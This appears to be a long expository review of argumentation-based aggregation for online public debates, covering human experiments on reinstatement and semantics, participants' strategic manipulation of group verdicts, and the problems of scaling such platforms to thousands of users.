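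They tested how well different methods identify a single true extension in artificial debates. In each debate, 100 voters accepted or rejected every argument, and reliability was the average share of arguments they judged correctly. With preferred extensions and 60% reliability, the best method identified the true extension in over 95% of cases. It scores each extension by the number of voters' agreements with it minus the number of disagreements. The Utilitarian and Egalitarian approval rules improved more slowly and needed about 80% reliability to identify the true extension in close to 100% of cases.

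This comparison puts the approval rules at a disadvantage. Converting the votes into approval ballots discards every rejection. Rossie and colleagues also adapted the rules, which were designed to choose several viewpoints, to choose only one unless there was a tie. The results are relevant to juries, but they don't show which rule best represents people who want different electoral systems.

The same paper criticises the 2024 simulations for spreading voters evenly around the chosen positions, using only one type of graph, and judging the rules by the representation score they were designed to maximise. The first two criticisms are fair, but the third is only partly so, because the 2024 study also measured how many of the original positions each rule recovered.

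### Who draws the attacks?

The viewpoints depend on the attacks. In the Canadian debate, the researchers decided that F2, about stable government, conflicts with P3, about swings in policy. But a voter could believe both that first-past-the-post produces stable governments and that proportional representation produces stable policies. Without this conflict, the number of contradictory ballots would fall from 21 to 7.

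The number of viewpoints the council could see would also fall from eight to four, and all four would contain F2, which only 40 of 187 voters approved. Nothing else attacks F2, and a preferred extension must include every argument that has no attackers.

Bernreiter and colleagues consider it feasible to identify attacks by hand in small discussions if the moderation is fair. Larger debates may need software that detects attacks automatically, though they say automatic detection still faces challenges. A platform could also ask participants to vote on the attacks, as in the model that dealt with the comment about turtles, but this would give them more work.

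### From viewpoints to a decision

Viewpoints can attribute opinions to people who never expressed them. The reform viewpoint contains both arguments for the single transferable vote, although only 16 voters approved either one. It includes them because a preferred extension has to be as large as possible, and the representation score doesn't penalize extra arguments. The compromise viewpoint combines F2 with M1, which nobody approved together. Displaying the number of approvals next to each argument would make this visible. Counting disapprovals, an extension the researchers suggest, would also help.

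A list of viewpoints also omits how many people each one represents. Reform and status quo look equally supported when listed side by side, but 154 voters have a higher score under reform, 20 under status quo, and 13 have the same score under both. Without these numbers, a council could mistake a large majority for an even split.

Even with the numbers, the council has to decide what to do. Grossi notes that representative selections of ideas have been studied almost exclusively in academic work, so there is little practical experience to guide the council. It could ask for a single viewpoint and treat that as the verdict. Utilitarian and MaxCov would both choose reform, which gives 135 voters a perfect score and 19 a score of 0. But that choice would also select the single transferable vote over the mixed-member system, even though only 18 of the 187 voters had approved any argument on that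 question. The council would do better to use the viewpoints to identify the open questions and then hold a separate vote on each.

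## Do people judge arguments as the models assume?

People usually lose confidence in an argument when they read an objection to it, and regain some of it when something defeats the objection. Researchers call this recovery reinstatement. Complete labellings and the formulas that turn votes into strengths both depend on it. In a complete labelling, for example, an argument is "in" once all its attackers are "out". Reinstatement was therefore the first assumption researchers tested on people.

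### Restoring a defeated argument

*Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment in which 20 people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai read six short sets of arguments. In one set, argument *A* is that Alex's car will stop because its battery is dead. Argument *B*, against *A*, is that the battery works because somebody replaced it today. Argument *C*, against *B*, is that nobody can have replaced it, because the garage was closed.

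Participants rated the conclusion of *A* from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). The average was 5.9 when they saw *A* alone, 4.0 when they also saw *B*, and 5.2 when they saw all three. *C* restored almost two thirds of the lost confidence.

A complete labelling would restore *A* fully. The product formula would not restore it fully if *B* kept some of its strength, which it probably did. In a separate check with 18 people, the counterarguments lowered confidence in the objections' conclusions only from 5.1 to 4.1, where 4 meant "as false as true". People who still half believe an objection have good reason not to return to their original confidence in *A*.

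A second experiment, with 47 people, compared this chain with a version in which two rival counterarguments attack *B*. For example, *B* is the argument that Cody flies because Cody is a bird, *C* that Cody is a rabbit, and *D* that Cody is a cat. *C* and *D* contradict each other, but either would defeat *B*. The grounded labelling, the most cautious one, leaves all four arguments undecided. The two preferred extensions, one with *C* and one with *D*, both contain *A*. Confidence in *A* recovered about as much as with a single counterargument, and Rahwan and colleagues take this as evidence for preferred extensions. But with so few people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

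In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated the first experiment online. Of the 390 volunteers they recruited for three versions, 309 finished. When the arguments appeared one at a time, *A*'s average rating was 5.61 alone and 5.21 after *B* and *C* had appeared, so the recovery was again incomplete.

Rahwan and colleagues had suggested that participants suppress their own doubts for the sake of the experiment, but stop doing so once the experimenter raises an objection. If so, showing all three arguments at once might prevent the loss. But the average in that version was 5.12, no higher than before. In the third version, participants first read the general rules behind the arguments, such as "a car stops if its battery is dead". Their ratings were higher throughout, but *A* still didn't recover fully.

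### Which way does an attack point?

Participants may also have had a different graph in mind from the researchers. Rahwan and colleagues treated *B*'s attack on *A* as one-way, but *A* assumes that the battery is dead and *B* concludes that it works, so each contradicts the other. If all the attacks in the example are mutual, one preferred extension contains only *B*, and the model would predict a lower rating for *A*.

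In *Directionality of Attacks in Natural Language Argumentation*, Cramer and Guillaume tested how people read conflicts between arguments. They showed pairs of arguments to 27 students, who marked each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. If a student accepted one and rejected the other, they counted this as seeing a one-way attack. If the student left both undecided, they counted it as seeing a mutual attack. Fourteen experts in argumentation theory marked the attacks directly.

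| How one argument conflicts with the other | Students: one-way | Students: mutual | Experts: one-way | Experts: mutual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their conclusions contradict each other | 14% | 65% | 0% | 86% |
| Its conclusion contradicts the other's premise | 16% | 69% | 42% | 52% |
| It denies a general rule that the other uses | 81% | 4% | 86% | 14% |
| It says the other's source is untrustworthy | 77% | 4% | 65% | under 1% |
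| It has more specific information | 65% | 20% | 60% | 24% |
| It cites more recent research | 56% | 38% | 36% | 57% |

The one-way figures count only attacks in the direction the researchers intended, except in the first row, which counts attacks in either direction. The second row includes the supposedly one-way attacks from the Dubai experiments. In that row, most students and about half the experts saw a mutual attack.

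Online debates have the same problem. If one resident assumes that a park is expensive to maintain and another replies that maintenance is cheap, many readers will see two conflicting claims of equal standing. The target-oriented framework and QuAD would record that the reply attacks the earlier comment, but not the reverse. A reply that questions the source of a claim fits these models better.

Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues raise a similar objection to an experiment by Rosenfeld and Kraus, whose participants did not follow the predictions of a model with attacks and supports. One argument was for buying an SUV, and the other was that it was too expensive. Rosenfeld and Kraus treated the second as a one-way attack on the first, but a participant could reasonably interpret the two as opposite recommendations.

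Polberg and Hunter ran another experiment in 2018 and concluded that models need support links as well as attacks, and degrees of belief as well as labels. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues cite Polberg and Hunter's observation that new and correct information doesn't necessarily change a person's beliefs. A model with degrees of belief can describe somebody who accepts a new objection but becomes only slightly less sure of the argument it attacks.

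### Larger graphs

For their next experiment, reported in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, Cramer and Guillaume (2018) selected arguments whose attacks most people had read as intended. 130 students individually judged each argument, discussed it in a small group and then judged it again, with only the final judgments counted.

The researchers compared these judgments with several semantics, which are rules for deciding which arguments are acceptable. An argument counted as accepted if every extension contained it, as rejected if every extension contained one of its attackers, and as undecided otherwise.

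In the simple chain, most of the 45 students accepted *A* and *C* and rejected *B*, as every standard semantics predicts. Another 60 students saw the version with two rival counterarguments. Grounded and preferred semantics disagree about *A* and *B* in that version, and preferred semantics matched the students' judgments much better.

| Subject of the arguments | Judgments matching preferred semantics | Judgments matching grounded semantics |
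|---|---|---|
| Scientific publications | 100% | 0% |
| A calculation tool | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| News reports | 67.5% | 27.5% |

The weaker result for news reports may be due to their content. One argument claimed that Donald Trump had shot a lion, which students may have found hard to believe regardless of how the arguments attacked one another.

Most students accepted *A*, rejected *B* and were undecided about *C* and *D*. This is not a complete labelling, because a rejected argument needs an accepted attacker, but it is sensible, since *B* fails whichever counterargument is right. The students were summarising two possible positions instead of choosing one. Plurality voting on labellings and the Caminada–Pigozzi operators require each participant to choose one position, so a platform that enforced this requirement would have to reject the most common answer.

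The remaining 25 students saw three arguments that attack one another in a cycle. All three also attack *B*, which attacks *A*. Grounded and preferred semantics leave all five arguments undecided, which matched only 12% of the judgments about *A* and *B*. CF2 semantics, which matched 56%, accepts one argument in the cycle at a time without requiring it to defend itself. Whichever one it accepts defeats *B*, so *A* is always accepted. But the students saw only one set of texts with this structure, and 32% of their judgments matched none of the three semantics.

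*Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2019) describes the most demanding test, which used 12 graphs with three to eight arguments each. Sixty-one students judged six graphs apiece, again with a group discussion. To keep outside knowledge from helping, the researchers invented an island with buried treasure, where each islander says where to dig and may add that another islander is untrustworthy. The students also saw a drawing of the attacks.

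| Semantics | Correct predictions, all 61 students | Correct predictions, 27 selected students |
|---|---|---|
| CF2 | 75.5% | 79.8% |
| Grounded | 75.0% | 73.1% |
| Preferred | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| Semi-stable | 62.8% | 65.8% |

Grounded semantics did far better than in the previous experiment. Cramer and Guillaume think the harder task led many students to answer "undecided" whenever they had any doubt. This is plausible, because 48 of the 60 arguments are undecided under grounded semantics. A student who always answered "undecided" would agree with it on 80% of the arguments without studying the attacks.

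The second column covers students who mostly followed rules common to all the semantics but gave at least one such answer that grounded semantics did not predict. Selecting students this way was certain to lower the score of grounded semantics. CF2's lead over preferred semantics is more informative, although CF2 did worse than the semantics it was compared with on a graph with a cycle of six arguments.

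### Does seeing the graph help?

In a 2022 experiment by Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic, people followed the principles of graded semantics more closely when they saw a graph of the attacks between arguments, according to *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation* (Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues, 2024). One of these principles, void precedence, requires an argument without attackers to be stronger than one with attackers. Another requires people to evaluate two sets of arguments alike if their graphs have the same shape. Participants did not follow the second principle, but those who saw the graph came closer to it. Most commenters on a city's website don't have this help, because they never see a graph of the attacks.

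Petrović and colleagues did not find the same benefit among 1,048 online participants from the UK and the US. Each participant saw one set of three arguments, with or without the graph, and rated the strength of each argument from 1 to 5. In one set, *A* is the claim that it won't rain today, *B* is the objection that there are clouds, and *C* is the reply that clouds of this type do not produce rain. The other set was about natural and laboratory-produced water, where many people prefer whatever seems natural.

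To comply with reinstatement, a participant had to rate *A* above *B*, and *C* at least as high as *A*. Between 10.3% and 16.5% did so, depending on the group, and the graph made no significant difference. Someone who chose all three ratings at random would comply 16% of the time. Compliance with void precedence was higher, at 44% to 70%, compared with 24% for random ratings.

In the rain version without a graph, the average ratings were 2.30 for *A*, 3.16 for *B* and 4.14 for *C*. Petrović and colleagues point out that *A* is a bare claim, while *B* and *C* give reasons. Participants may simply have rated how well each argument was made.

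This result is compatible with the one from Dubai, where people rated the same argument before and after the others appeared, because defeating an objection can raise confidence in *A* without raising it above confidence in *B*. The product formula also allows this if the starting strengths differ. With starting strengths of 0.3 for *A*, 0.6 for *B* and 0.5 for *C*, *B* ends at 0.30 and *A* at 0.21. A formula that gives all arguments the same starting strength would miss this difference. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026), which applies gradual semantics to a forum where people try to change one another's minds, reports that researchers have paid little attention to how to set these strengths for real discussions.

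The two graph experiments also differed in preparation. Participants in the 2022 experiment completed a tutorial and several tasks before rating the arguments, while those in the 2024 experiment finished in 100 seconds on average. A platform that displays a graph without explaining it will probably get results closer to those of the second experiment. A programming error also left the 2024 groups unequal in size, ranging from 116 to 400 people, which made effects harder to detect.

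### Which group verdict do people prefer?

The experiments so far concern one person's judgments. In *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence*, Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues (2017) asked 400 online participants in the US what a divided group should decide. Each participant read descriptions of six ten-person committees, one of which was a jury.

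The jury has to decide whether there is evidence against a suspect called Stephen. A witness saw him near the crime scene. One juror could object that it was dark, and another could answer that the area was well lit. A second objection is that the witness hates Stephen, and the answer is that the witness hardly knew him. In one condition, six jurors reject both objections and accept both answers, while the other four do the reverse.

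Participants could choose between two verdicts for the jury. One was to follow the majority and conclude that there is evidence against Stephen, in line with the plurality principle. The other was to declare the jury undecided and leave the matter to a new committee. This follows the compatibility principle behind the Caminada–Pigozzi operators, under which the group never accepts what a member rejects, or the reverse.

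Overall, 64% of the answers favoured the majority's verdict. Each participant saw either 6–4 or 9–1 votes, in one of four wordings, and read about decisions that did or did not harm an individual. The majority's verdict had a significant lead in 11 of the 16 combinations, and "undecided" did not have a significant lead in any.

Support for the majority was weaker when the decision would harm somebody, such as a footballer facing a ban (59%, against 68% for other decisions). It was also weaker after a close vote (58% for 6–4 votes). The paper reports 64% for 9–1 votes, but that cannot be right if the average for 6–4 and 9–1 votes is also 64%, and its statistical table implies about 70%. When the vote was close and the decision would harm somebody, participants had no clear preference for either verdict.

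The main advantage claimed for the Caminada–Pigozzi operators made no detectable difference. Some participants read that every committee member would have to defend the decision in public, and others read that all members would share the blame for a mistake. Neither group was significantly more willing to choose "undecided".

Awad and colleagues suggest a reason. Let *D*ₒ be the discomfort of defending a verdict one voted against, and *D*ᵤ the discomfort of defending indecision when one had a firm view. In a committee of *N* people with a minority of *m*, following the majority causes less total discomfort if:

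*D*ᵤ > (*m*/*N*) × *D*ₒ

After a 6–4 vote, this holds if defending indecision is more than 40% as uncomfortable as defending the opposite view. After a 9–1 vote, the threshold is 10%.

The experiment left out the hardest kind of case, a group like the court whose majority contradicts itself. Every committee had two blocs, each with a consistent position, so the majority's labels always formed a complete labelling, and the operators gained no advantage from guaranteeing a consistent result. Participants also compared two verdicts without seeing the rules behind them, and "undecided" always meant delay, so some may have disliked the delay more than they liked majority rule.

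The researchers noticed afterwards that in one scenario, a debate about school uniforms, an argument might not defeat the objection it was meant to answer. Removing that scenario made no major difference to the results.

### Is the model wrong, or are the people?

All these experiments used small graphs and mostly invented texts, and the participants were students, volunteers or people recruited online or in public places. These conditions help isolate the effect of an attack, but they also make the task easier than following a real debate, especially where participants had instructions, a drawing and a group discussion. A resident skimming hundreds of comments has none of this help and usually has a stake in the outcome. The experiments can therefore show that people are able to follow a principle, but not how often they do on a public platform.

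Rahwan and colleagues think that human judgments should help validate the models. Researchers have often defended a semantics with an example where its answer seems right, and then someone else has found an example where it seems wrong. Experiments at least replace one researcher's intuition with those of many people. In *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren found that people's judgments of arguments in plain English matched the formal theory in most cases, which is encouraging for this approach.

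Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues object that Dung's model describes how people should reason. People make many mistakes with probabilities, but nobody concludes that probability theory is wrong. On this view, an argument's incomplete recovery after an objection to it is defeated may be a human error, and researchers would need a separate argument for building it into a formula. Prakken, one of the three, accepts a weaker role for experiments in checking that people can understand a theory's concepts and meet its standards without too much difficulty.

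An argument can convince people without withstanding objections, so persuasiveness has to be tested separately from robustness. *GRASP* (2026), which presents a method for ranking arguments by the attacks between them, reports that structural robustness and persuasiveness are distinct.

When residents in a public debate judge arguments differently from the model, whether the model is wrong depends on where they differ. Residents are the best authority on what they meant, so if they intended a mutual conflict and the model records a one-way attack, the model is wrong. It is also wrong if it treats indecision between two good counterarguments as an invalid opinion. But if residents still reject a proposal after somebody has answered the only posted objection, they may be mistaken, or they may have another objection that nobody has posted. The city can ask them which it is before changing the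 model or the verdict.

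## Can participants steer the outcome by misreporting or adding links?

Participants can steer the outcome under most rules that use the links between arguments, because a vote on one argument then affects the verdict on another. An aggregation rule is strategy-proof if no participant can get an outcome she prefers by reporting opinions she doesn't hold. Whether a rule is strategy-proof depends partly on what participants want, so results about strategy-proofness always assume something about their preferences.

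Suppose the three judges in the contract case vote on the contract and the breach, and the court derives its verdict from the two answers. If everybody votes honestly, the defendant is liable. Judge 1 thinks there was a contract but no breach, so she considers this verdict wrong. If she also votes against the contract, only Judge 3 still finds a contract, and the court clears the defendant.

### Why independence protects against misreporting

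Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, distinguish the opportunity to manipulate from the incentive. A participant has an opportunity if the group disagrees with her about some proposition but would agree with her if she submitted different judgments. Dietrich and List proved that a rule that accepts all consistent and complete judgments offers no such opportunity exactly when it is independent and monotonic.

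The proof starts with an independent rule, under which only the votes on a proposition affect its result. A participant who accepts a proposition that the group rejects can therefore influence that result only by voting against the proposition, and monotonicity ensures that this won't help her. Now suppose the rule isn't independent. Then a participant can sometimes change the group's answer on a proposition by changing only her votes on other propositions. Since her vote on the proposition itself stays the same, the group disagrees with her under one of the two sets of judgments. If that set is her sincere one, she can bring the group into agreement with her by submitting the other.

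A participant who can manipulate the outcome has an incentive to do so only if she prefers the result. In one of Dietrich and List's examples, the owner of an oil company believes that carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming but wants the group to deny it, because her taxes depend on the answer. For their main results, Dietrich and List instead assume that participants want the group to share their judgments, meaning that a participant likes one result at least as much as another if it agrees with her wherever the other does.

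Under this assumption, a rule is strategy-proof exactly when it offers no opportunities to manipulate. For connected questions like the court's, only dictatorships are strategy-proof among rules that always give complete and consistent judgments and leave every proposition open to both acceptance and rejection. Requiring more than two thirds of the votes for every finding is also strategy-proof, but it would leave the court without a decision.

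If the judges care only about getting the reasons right, voting on the premises is strategy-proof, so Judge 1 gains nothing by lying about the contract. If they care only about the verdict, a judge who opposes liability never does worse by voting against both premises, and sometimes does better. When all the judges vote on the premises according to the verdict they want, the court reaches the same verdict as in a simple vote on liability. A city that derived its decisions from residents' reasons could therefore end up with what is effectively a vote on the proposal, along with false information about the reasons.

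### Lies about a shared graph

Caminada, Pigozzi and Podlaszewski (2011), in *Manipulation in Group Argument Evaluation*, asked whether lying pays under the sceptical and credulous operators that Caminada and Pigozzi had designed to keep the group from contradicting any member. They assume that each participant most wants the group to adopt her own labelling, and ranks other results by how far they are from it. Awad, Caminada and colleagues (2016), in *Pareto Optimality and Strategy Proofness in Group Argument Evaluation (Extended Version)*, added the super-credulous operator and considered eight types of preference, which differ in three ways:

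- A participant may count her disagreements with each result, or she may prefer one result to another only if it removes some disagreements and adds none.
- She may treat the three labels as equally far apart, or place "undecided" halfway between "in" and "out".
- She may count every argument separately, or count arguments that always determine each other's labels, such as "breach" and "no breach", as one issue.

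Suppose the court has only Judges 1 and 2, who reject damages for different reasons. The sceptical operator leaves all five arguments undecided, so each judge disagrees with the result on all five. But Judge 1 could pretend to agree with Judge 2 that there was no contract, while still denying the breach. The group then finds that there was no contract and rejects damages. Judge 1 disagrees with this result on four arguments, and Judge 2 on two.

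Caminada and colleagues call this a benevolent lie, because it helps somebody else as well as the liar and harms nobody. Under the sceptical operator, every lie that benefits the liar is benevolent, for all eight types of preference. The reason is clearest for participants who accept no new disagreements. A liar of this type already agrees with every accept or reject label in the honest result, so she wants to keep those labels and can gain only by adding more. The operator adds a label only if everyone else has submitted it, so the others welcome the additions too.

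Judge 1's lie helps her only if she considers "undecided" as bad as the opposite of her view. If she considers it halfway between the two, a result that contradicts her view counts twice as much as an undecided one. The honest result then differs from her view by five points and the result of lying by six, so she does better by telling the truth.

Under either measure, the lie has another drawback for Judge 1, who would have to defend the finding that there was no contract although she believes there was one. The operators prevent such contradictions only for people who submit their real opinions.

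The credulous operator also allows harmful lies. Suppose one detective in the murder case believes the alibi, while another has no view and wants the team to keep an open mind. The operator adopts the first detective's whole position because nobody contradicts it. If the second detective pretends to believe the crime-scene evidence, the two positions conflict and the team is undecided about everything. She gets exactly the result she wanted, but her colleague now disagrees with it on all three arguments.

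Awad and colleagues also tested whether the results are Pareto optimal, which means that no alternative is better for somebody and worse for nobody.

| How participants compare results | Sceptical operator | Credulous and super-credulous operators |
|---|---|---|
| No new disagreements, labels equally far apart | Pareto optimal; lies can pay but are benevolent | Pareto optimal; lies can harm others |
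| No new disagreements, "undecided" halfway | Pareto optimal; strategy-proof | Pareto optimal; lies can harm others |
| Number of disagreements, either distance | Pareto optimal; lies can pay but are benevolent | Not always Pareto optimal; lies can harm others |

In an example from Caminada and colleagues, the credulous result differs from each of two members' labellings on five arguments, even though another compatible position differs from each on only four.

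The sceptical operator is Pareto optimal even though a benevolent lie can improve its result for everyone. Both are true because Awad and colleagues compare the sceptical result just with positions that accept only what every member really accepts and reject only what every member really rejects. The result of Judge 1's lie isn't one of those positions.

The sceptical operator is therefore the safest of the three, but it also leaves the most undecided. Its good results depend on participants caring about every argument in the graph. Many residents probably care mainly about whether the proposal passes, and none of the eight types describes them.

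### Hiding arguments

A participant can also influence a debate by keeping quiet. Suppose a resident proposes free entry to a park. Somebody objects that the park needs the ticket money for maintenance, and somebody else replies that the city can use its budget surplus. The resident knows that the city has already spent the surplus. The proposal stands if she says nothing, but if she posts this fact, she defeats the reply and restores the objection, which then defeats the proposal.

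Early research on hiding arguments assumed that each participant wants the group to accept as many of her own arguments as possible. Under that assumption, and with some restrictions on the shape of the graph, grounded reasoning gives nobody a reason to hide anything. Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé (2009), in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, considered the assumption too narrow. They studied participants who care about particular "focal" arguments and who can lie about arguments as well as hide them.

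The resident's goal is a focal argument in this sense, and the graph explains why she benefits from withholding her fact. Under grounded reasoning, posting an argument can hurt a proposal only if a chain with an odd number of attacks leads from the argument to the proposal. The chain from her fact to the proposal has three attacks.

Awad and colleagues say that people who evaluate a fixed graph are like a jury, while people who supply the arguments are like litigators. Residents on a platform do both, so they can hide an inconvenient fact, such as the surplus, and then vote dishonestly on the arguments that remain. An aggregation rule can't recover a fact that nobody has posted. A public debate offers some protection, because anyone else who knows about the surplus can mention it.

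### Three ways to change the sports-centre verdict

Ganzer and colleagues did not test for strategy-proofness in the sports-centre model, where participants rate both statements and links. Recalculating their example with altered ratings and links shows that participants can manipulate each of the three basic rules. The table assumes that the proposal passes if its score is zero or more.

| Change | Rule | Score before | Score after |
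|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 rates the centre at 1 instead of 0.9 | Direct | −0.03 | 0 |
| Participant 1 rates higher property values at 1 instead of −1 | Recursive | −0.33 | 0.05 |
| Somebody removes the second link to the loss of historical character | Indirect | 0.08 | 0.25 |

The direct rule averages only the ratings of the centre, so it is independent and monotonic. Dietrich and List's theorem doesn't rule out manipulation here, because it covers yes-or-no judgments and these ratings are on a numerical scale. Participant 1 can exaggerate her rating to pull the average towards her real opinion, and her opponents can do the same. If all three participants choose the most extreme rating on their side, the average becomes a majority vote, with one in favour and two against, and the score is −0.33.

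Under the recursive rule, Participant 1 gets the centre approved by claiming to welcome higher property values, which she dislikes. Any rating above about 0.76 is enough. She doesn't need to know how the others voted, because a higher rating for property values can only raise the centre's score.

The lie also makes her look more reasonable, because her honest ratings are incoherent while her false ones are coherent for any tolerance above about 0.31. A platform that asked incoherent participants to reconsider would therefore ask her to do so only if she had been honest.

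The third change requires no dishonest ratings, because the indirect rule counts the loss of historical character once for each link that leads to it. If an opponent added a third link to that loss and everybody rated it like the one about demolishing the listed building, the score would fall from 0.08 to −0.02 and the proposal would fail. Supporters could likewise add a second link to new businesses, which would raise the score from 0.08 to 0.23 if it were rated like the existing one.

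Copies affect other models as well. In Dung's model, a copy of a refuted objection has no attackers, so it defeats its target until somebody posts the refutation again. Under the product formula, an equally popular copy of the 50% objection would lower the 80% argument from 0.40 to 0.20.

### What the remedies cost

If the median replaced the average, Participant 1 could not change the result by exaggerating. The median rating of the centre is −0.5 whatever she reports, because the other two both chose −0.5. In any group with an odd number of voters, a false rating either leaves the median unchanged or moves it away from the voter's real opinion. But the median does not reflect how strongly people feel, and with a threshold of zero it amounts to a majority vote in such a group. For example, two residents who rate a new road at 0.1 would outvote a third who rates it at −1 because it would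 pass her bedroom window.

Medians can also make other manipulations more effective. Suppose the recursive rule used median ratings for the statements at the ends of the chains but still used average ratings for the links. Participant 1's lie about property values would then move the centre's score from −0.57 to 0.57, because her rating determines the median for that statement.

Merging duplicates removes the reward for repetition, but somebody has to decide what counts as a duplicate. If a moderator kept the link about the listed building rather than the general claim about historical character, the indirect score would be 0.19 instead of 0.25. Merging can also remove a real difference of opinion, since a resident may doubt that a modern building would spoil the neighbourhood but be sure that demolishing a historic one would. Counting only the strongest objection to each argument would also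 make copies harmless, but it would ignore other objections that make different points.

Moderators who merge contributions can steer the outcome themselves. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) study a related power in *Choosing the Lens*, the power to choose the perspectives from which a group evaluates a fixed set of arguments. For example, a team that wants to change a software service may be able to influence whether performance, reliability or finance reviewers consider the plan. In their model, switching off a perspective reverses the attacks that its arguments make.

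In one example with four arguments, the target fails under every ranking of the perspectives as long as all of them are active. It succeeds if the organiser switches off the target's own perspective, because this disables an objection from that perspective, and an argument from another perspective defeats the only other objection. Deciding whether any choice of active perspectives makes the target succeed is NP-complete under grounded reasoning when some perspectives are mandatory. This complexity offers little protection in practice, because an organiser with ten optional perspectives can have a computer try all 1,024 combinations.

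A platform could also limit how many arguments or links each person may add. The limit would slow down people who post copies, but it would also restrict a resident who has read the planning documents and found five separate problems. A group could get around it by dividing the copies among its members.

A group can manipulate even a strategy-proof rule by coordinating its votes. *Group Manipulation in Judgment Aggregation* (2016) introduced this problem to the field. For example, five residents hold majority votes on unconnected proposals for a playground, a market and a garden. Two residents oppose all three. Each of the others wants a different two of the three, so every proposal gets two votes and fails. No resident can do better by lying alone. But if the three supporters agree to vote for everything, all the proposals pass, and each supporter gets both projects she wanted and only one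 she didn't.

The most reliable protection against misreporting by individual voters is a yes-or-no vote on the proposal alone. Dietrich and List show that this is strategy-proof, but it produces no collective judgment on the reasons, so a city that has to justify its decision would need to find its reasons elsewhere. Residents would still have an incentive to post copies and hide facts, because both can change how other people vote.

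## What goes wrong when thousands of people take part?

When thousands of people take part in a debate, they write far more than anyone can read, so most of the possible votes on comments are never cast. Even if everyone is honest, the result then depends on who saw which comments and how the platform treats missing votes. Computers handle this volume of comments and votes much better than people do.

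### Computing time and reading time

Ganzer and colleagues timed the recursive rule, the slowest of their rules for the sports-centre model, on artificial debates with 100 to 200 statements and one to five million participants whose opinions were random. A desktop computer processed each debate in less than 1.6 seconds. The largest real case they know of is a British petition about Brexit with 6.1 million participants, but they point out that these people were in effect voting on a single proposal. They think Helsinki's participatory budget, with 54,246 registered people, is probably more typical.

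The rule is fast because the program only averages the ratings and works through the graph once. Methods based on preferred extensions can be much slower, since even checking whether any preferred extension contains a given argument is NP-complete. But that difficulty comes from the pattern of attacks, not the number of voters, and it disappears for threaded comments.

Participants' time is the tighter limit. A debate with one proposal and 199 other statements has at least 199 links, so a complete opinion in the relational model contains at least 399 ratings. At ten seconds per rating, a resident would need more than an hour.

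Real participants vote on only a small share of what others submit. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) describes a Polis debate about regulating ride-sharing in Taiwan, where the average participant voted on 10.57 of the 197 comments submitted, or about 5%. *Reassessing the Impact of Reading Behaviour in Online Debates* (Thieyre, Beynier and colleagues, 2024) reports 590,261 votes on 377,182 claims on Kialo, fewer than two per claim. At least half the claims had no votes.

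### What does silence mean?

Suppose 1,000 people take part in a debate, but only ten see a particular statement, and all ten give it the highest rating, 1. If the platform averages only the ratings people gave, the result is 10/10 = 1. But the relational model requires a rating from everybody, and 0 means neutral. If the platform enters 0 for the 990 people who never saw the statement, the average is 10/1,000 = 0.01.

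Now suppose everybody sees a second statement, which 510 people rate at 1 and 490 at −1, for an average of 0.02. Counting silence as neutral therefore ranks this divisive statement above the first, which nobody has opposed. Ignoring silence puts the first statement far ahead, even though only ten people rated it.

A more cautious approach is to work out what the missing votes could change. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (2021) examines whether a selection of candidates would represent voters fairly however they completed their ballots, or only if they completed them in a certain way. For one type of partial ballot, a computer can answer both questions quickly. The same reasoning shows that the first statement's true average could be anything from −0.98 to 1, which is accurate but too wide a range to be much help to a city.

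If the platform chose the ten voters at random, their unanimous approval would suggest that most of the other 990 people would approve too. If the author sent the statement to ten friends, their approval would be almost no evidence of what the others think. A platform therefore needs to record who saw each statement and why, as well as who voted on it.

### Who sees which comments

On some platforms, users view only 3% of the comments, according to research cited in *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums* (2024). Many news sites show the newest comments first or let readers sort by votes. Sorting by votes can discourage minority opinions and tempt people to write whatever will be popular. The comments at the top also get more readers and therefore more votes, which helps keep them there.

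Grossi distinguishes platforms that show everyone the same ranking, as LiquidFeedback does, from those that show different ideas to different people, as Polis and AllOurIdeas do. Polis still ranks statements, but only to set the probability that a participant sees each one, so low-ranked statements have some chance of being read. Grossi considers it an open question how to define a ranking that both reflects opinion so far and gives neglected ideas enough exposure.

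Late arguments are at a disadvantage under any of these systems. If 900 of 1,000 participants have left before somebody posts an argument, at most 100 can vote on it. When silence counts as neutral, its average rating can't exceed 0.1, even if all 100 give it the highest score.

Under accept-or-reject rules, late arguments have the opposite problem, because a comment wins by default until somebody answers it. Boschi and colleagues tried leaving unanswered comments out of the count of winners on Kialo, but these comments still influenced the result because they determined whether the comments above them won.

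Showing statements at random would make the votes on a platform more representative of its users, but those users have chosen to take part. In Helsinki, 54,246 people registered, about 10% of the city's voters. Even if all of them had rated everything, no one could have told from the votes how the other 90% differed from them.

### Reading only part of a debate

Partial reading can also change which arguments appear to win. In the earlier example about Alex's car, the first argument is that the battery is dead, the second is that somebody replaced it today, and the third is that nobody can have replaced it because the garage was closed. The first and third win. Young, Joglekar and colleagues (2018), in *Approximations to Truth in Online Comment Networks*, use a chain like this to show that reading more can make a reader's judgment of which arguments win less accurate. A reader who stops after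 the first argument correctly thinks it wins, but one who stops after the second wrongly thinks that the second wins and the first loses.

Young, Joglekar and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking comment sorting policies in online debates*, measured this effect on Kialo. They work out which arguments win in the full debate and which appear to win after a reader has seen the first few. The overlap is the number of arguments in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. Their five-argument example could describe a debate about a park:

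- *a*: Entrance should be free.
- *b*, supporting *a*: More families would visit.
- *c*, attacking *b*: Attendance didn't rise on previous free days.
- *d*, supporting *c*: The ticket office's records confirm this.
- *e*, supporting *b*: Families say the price keeps them away.

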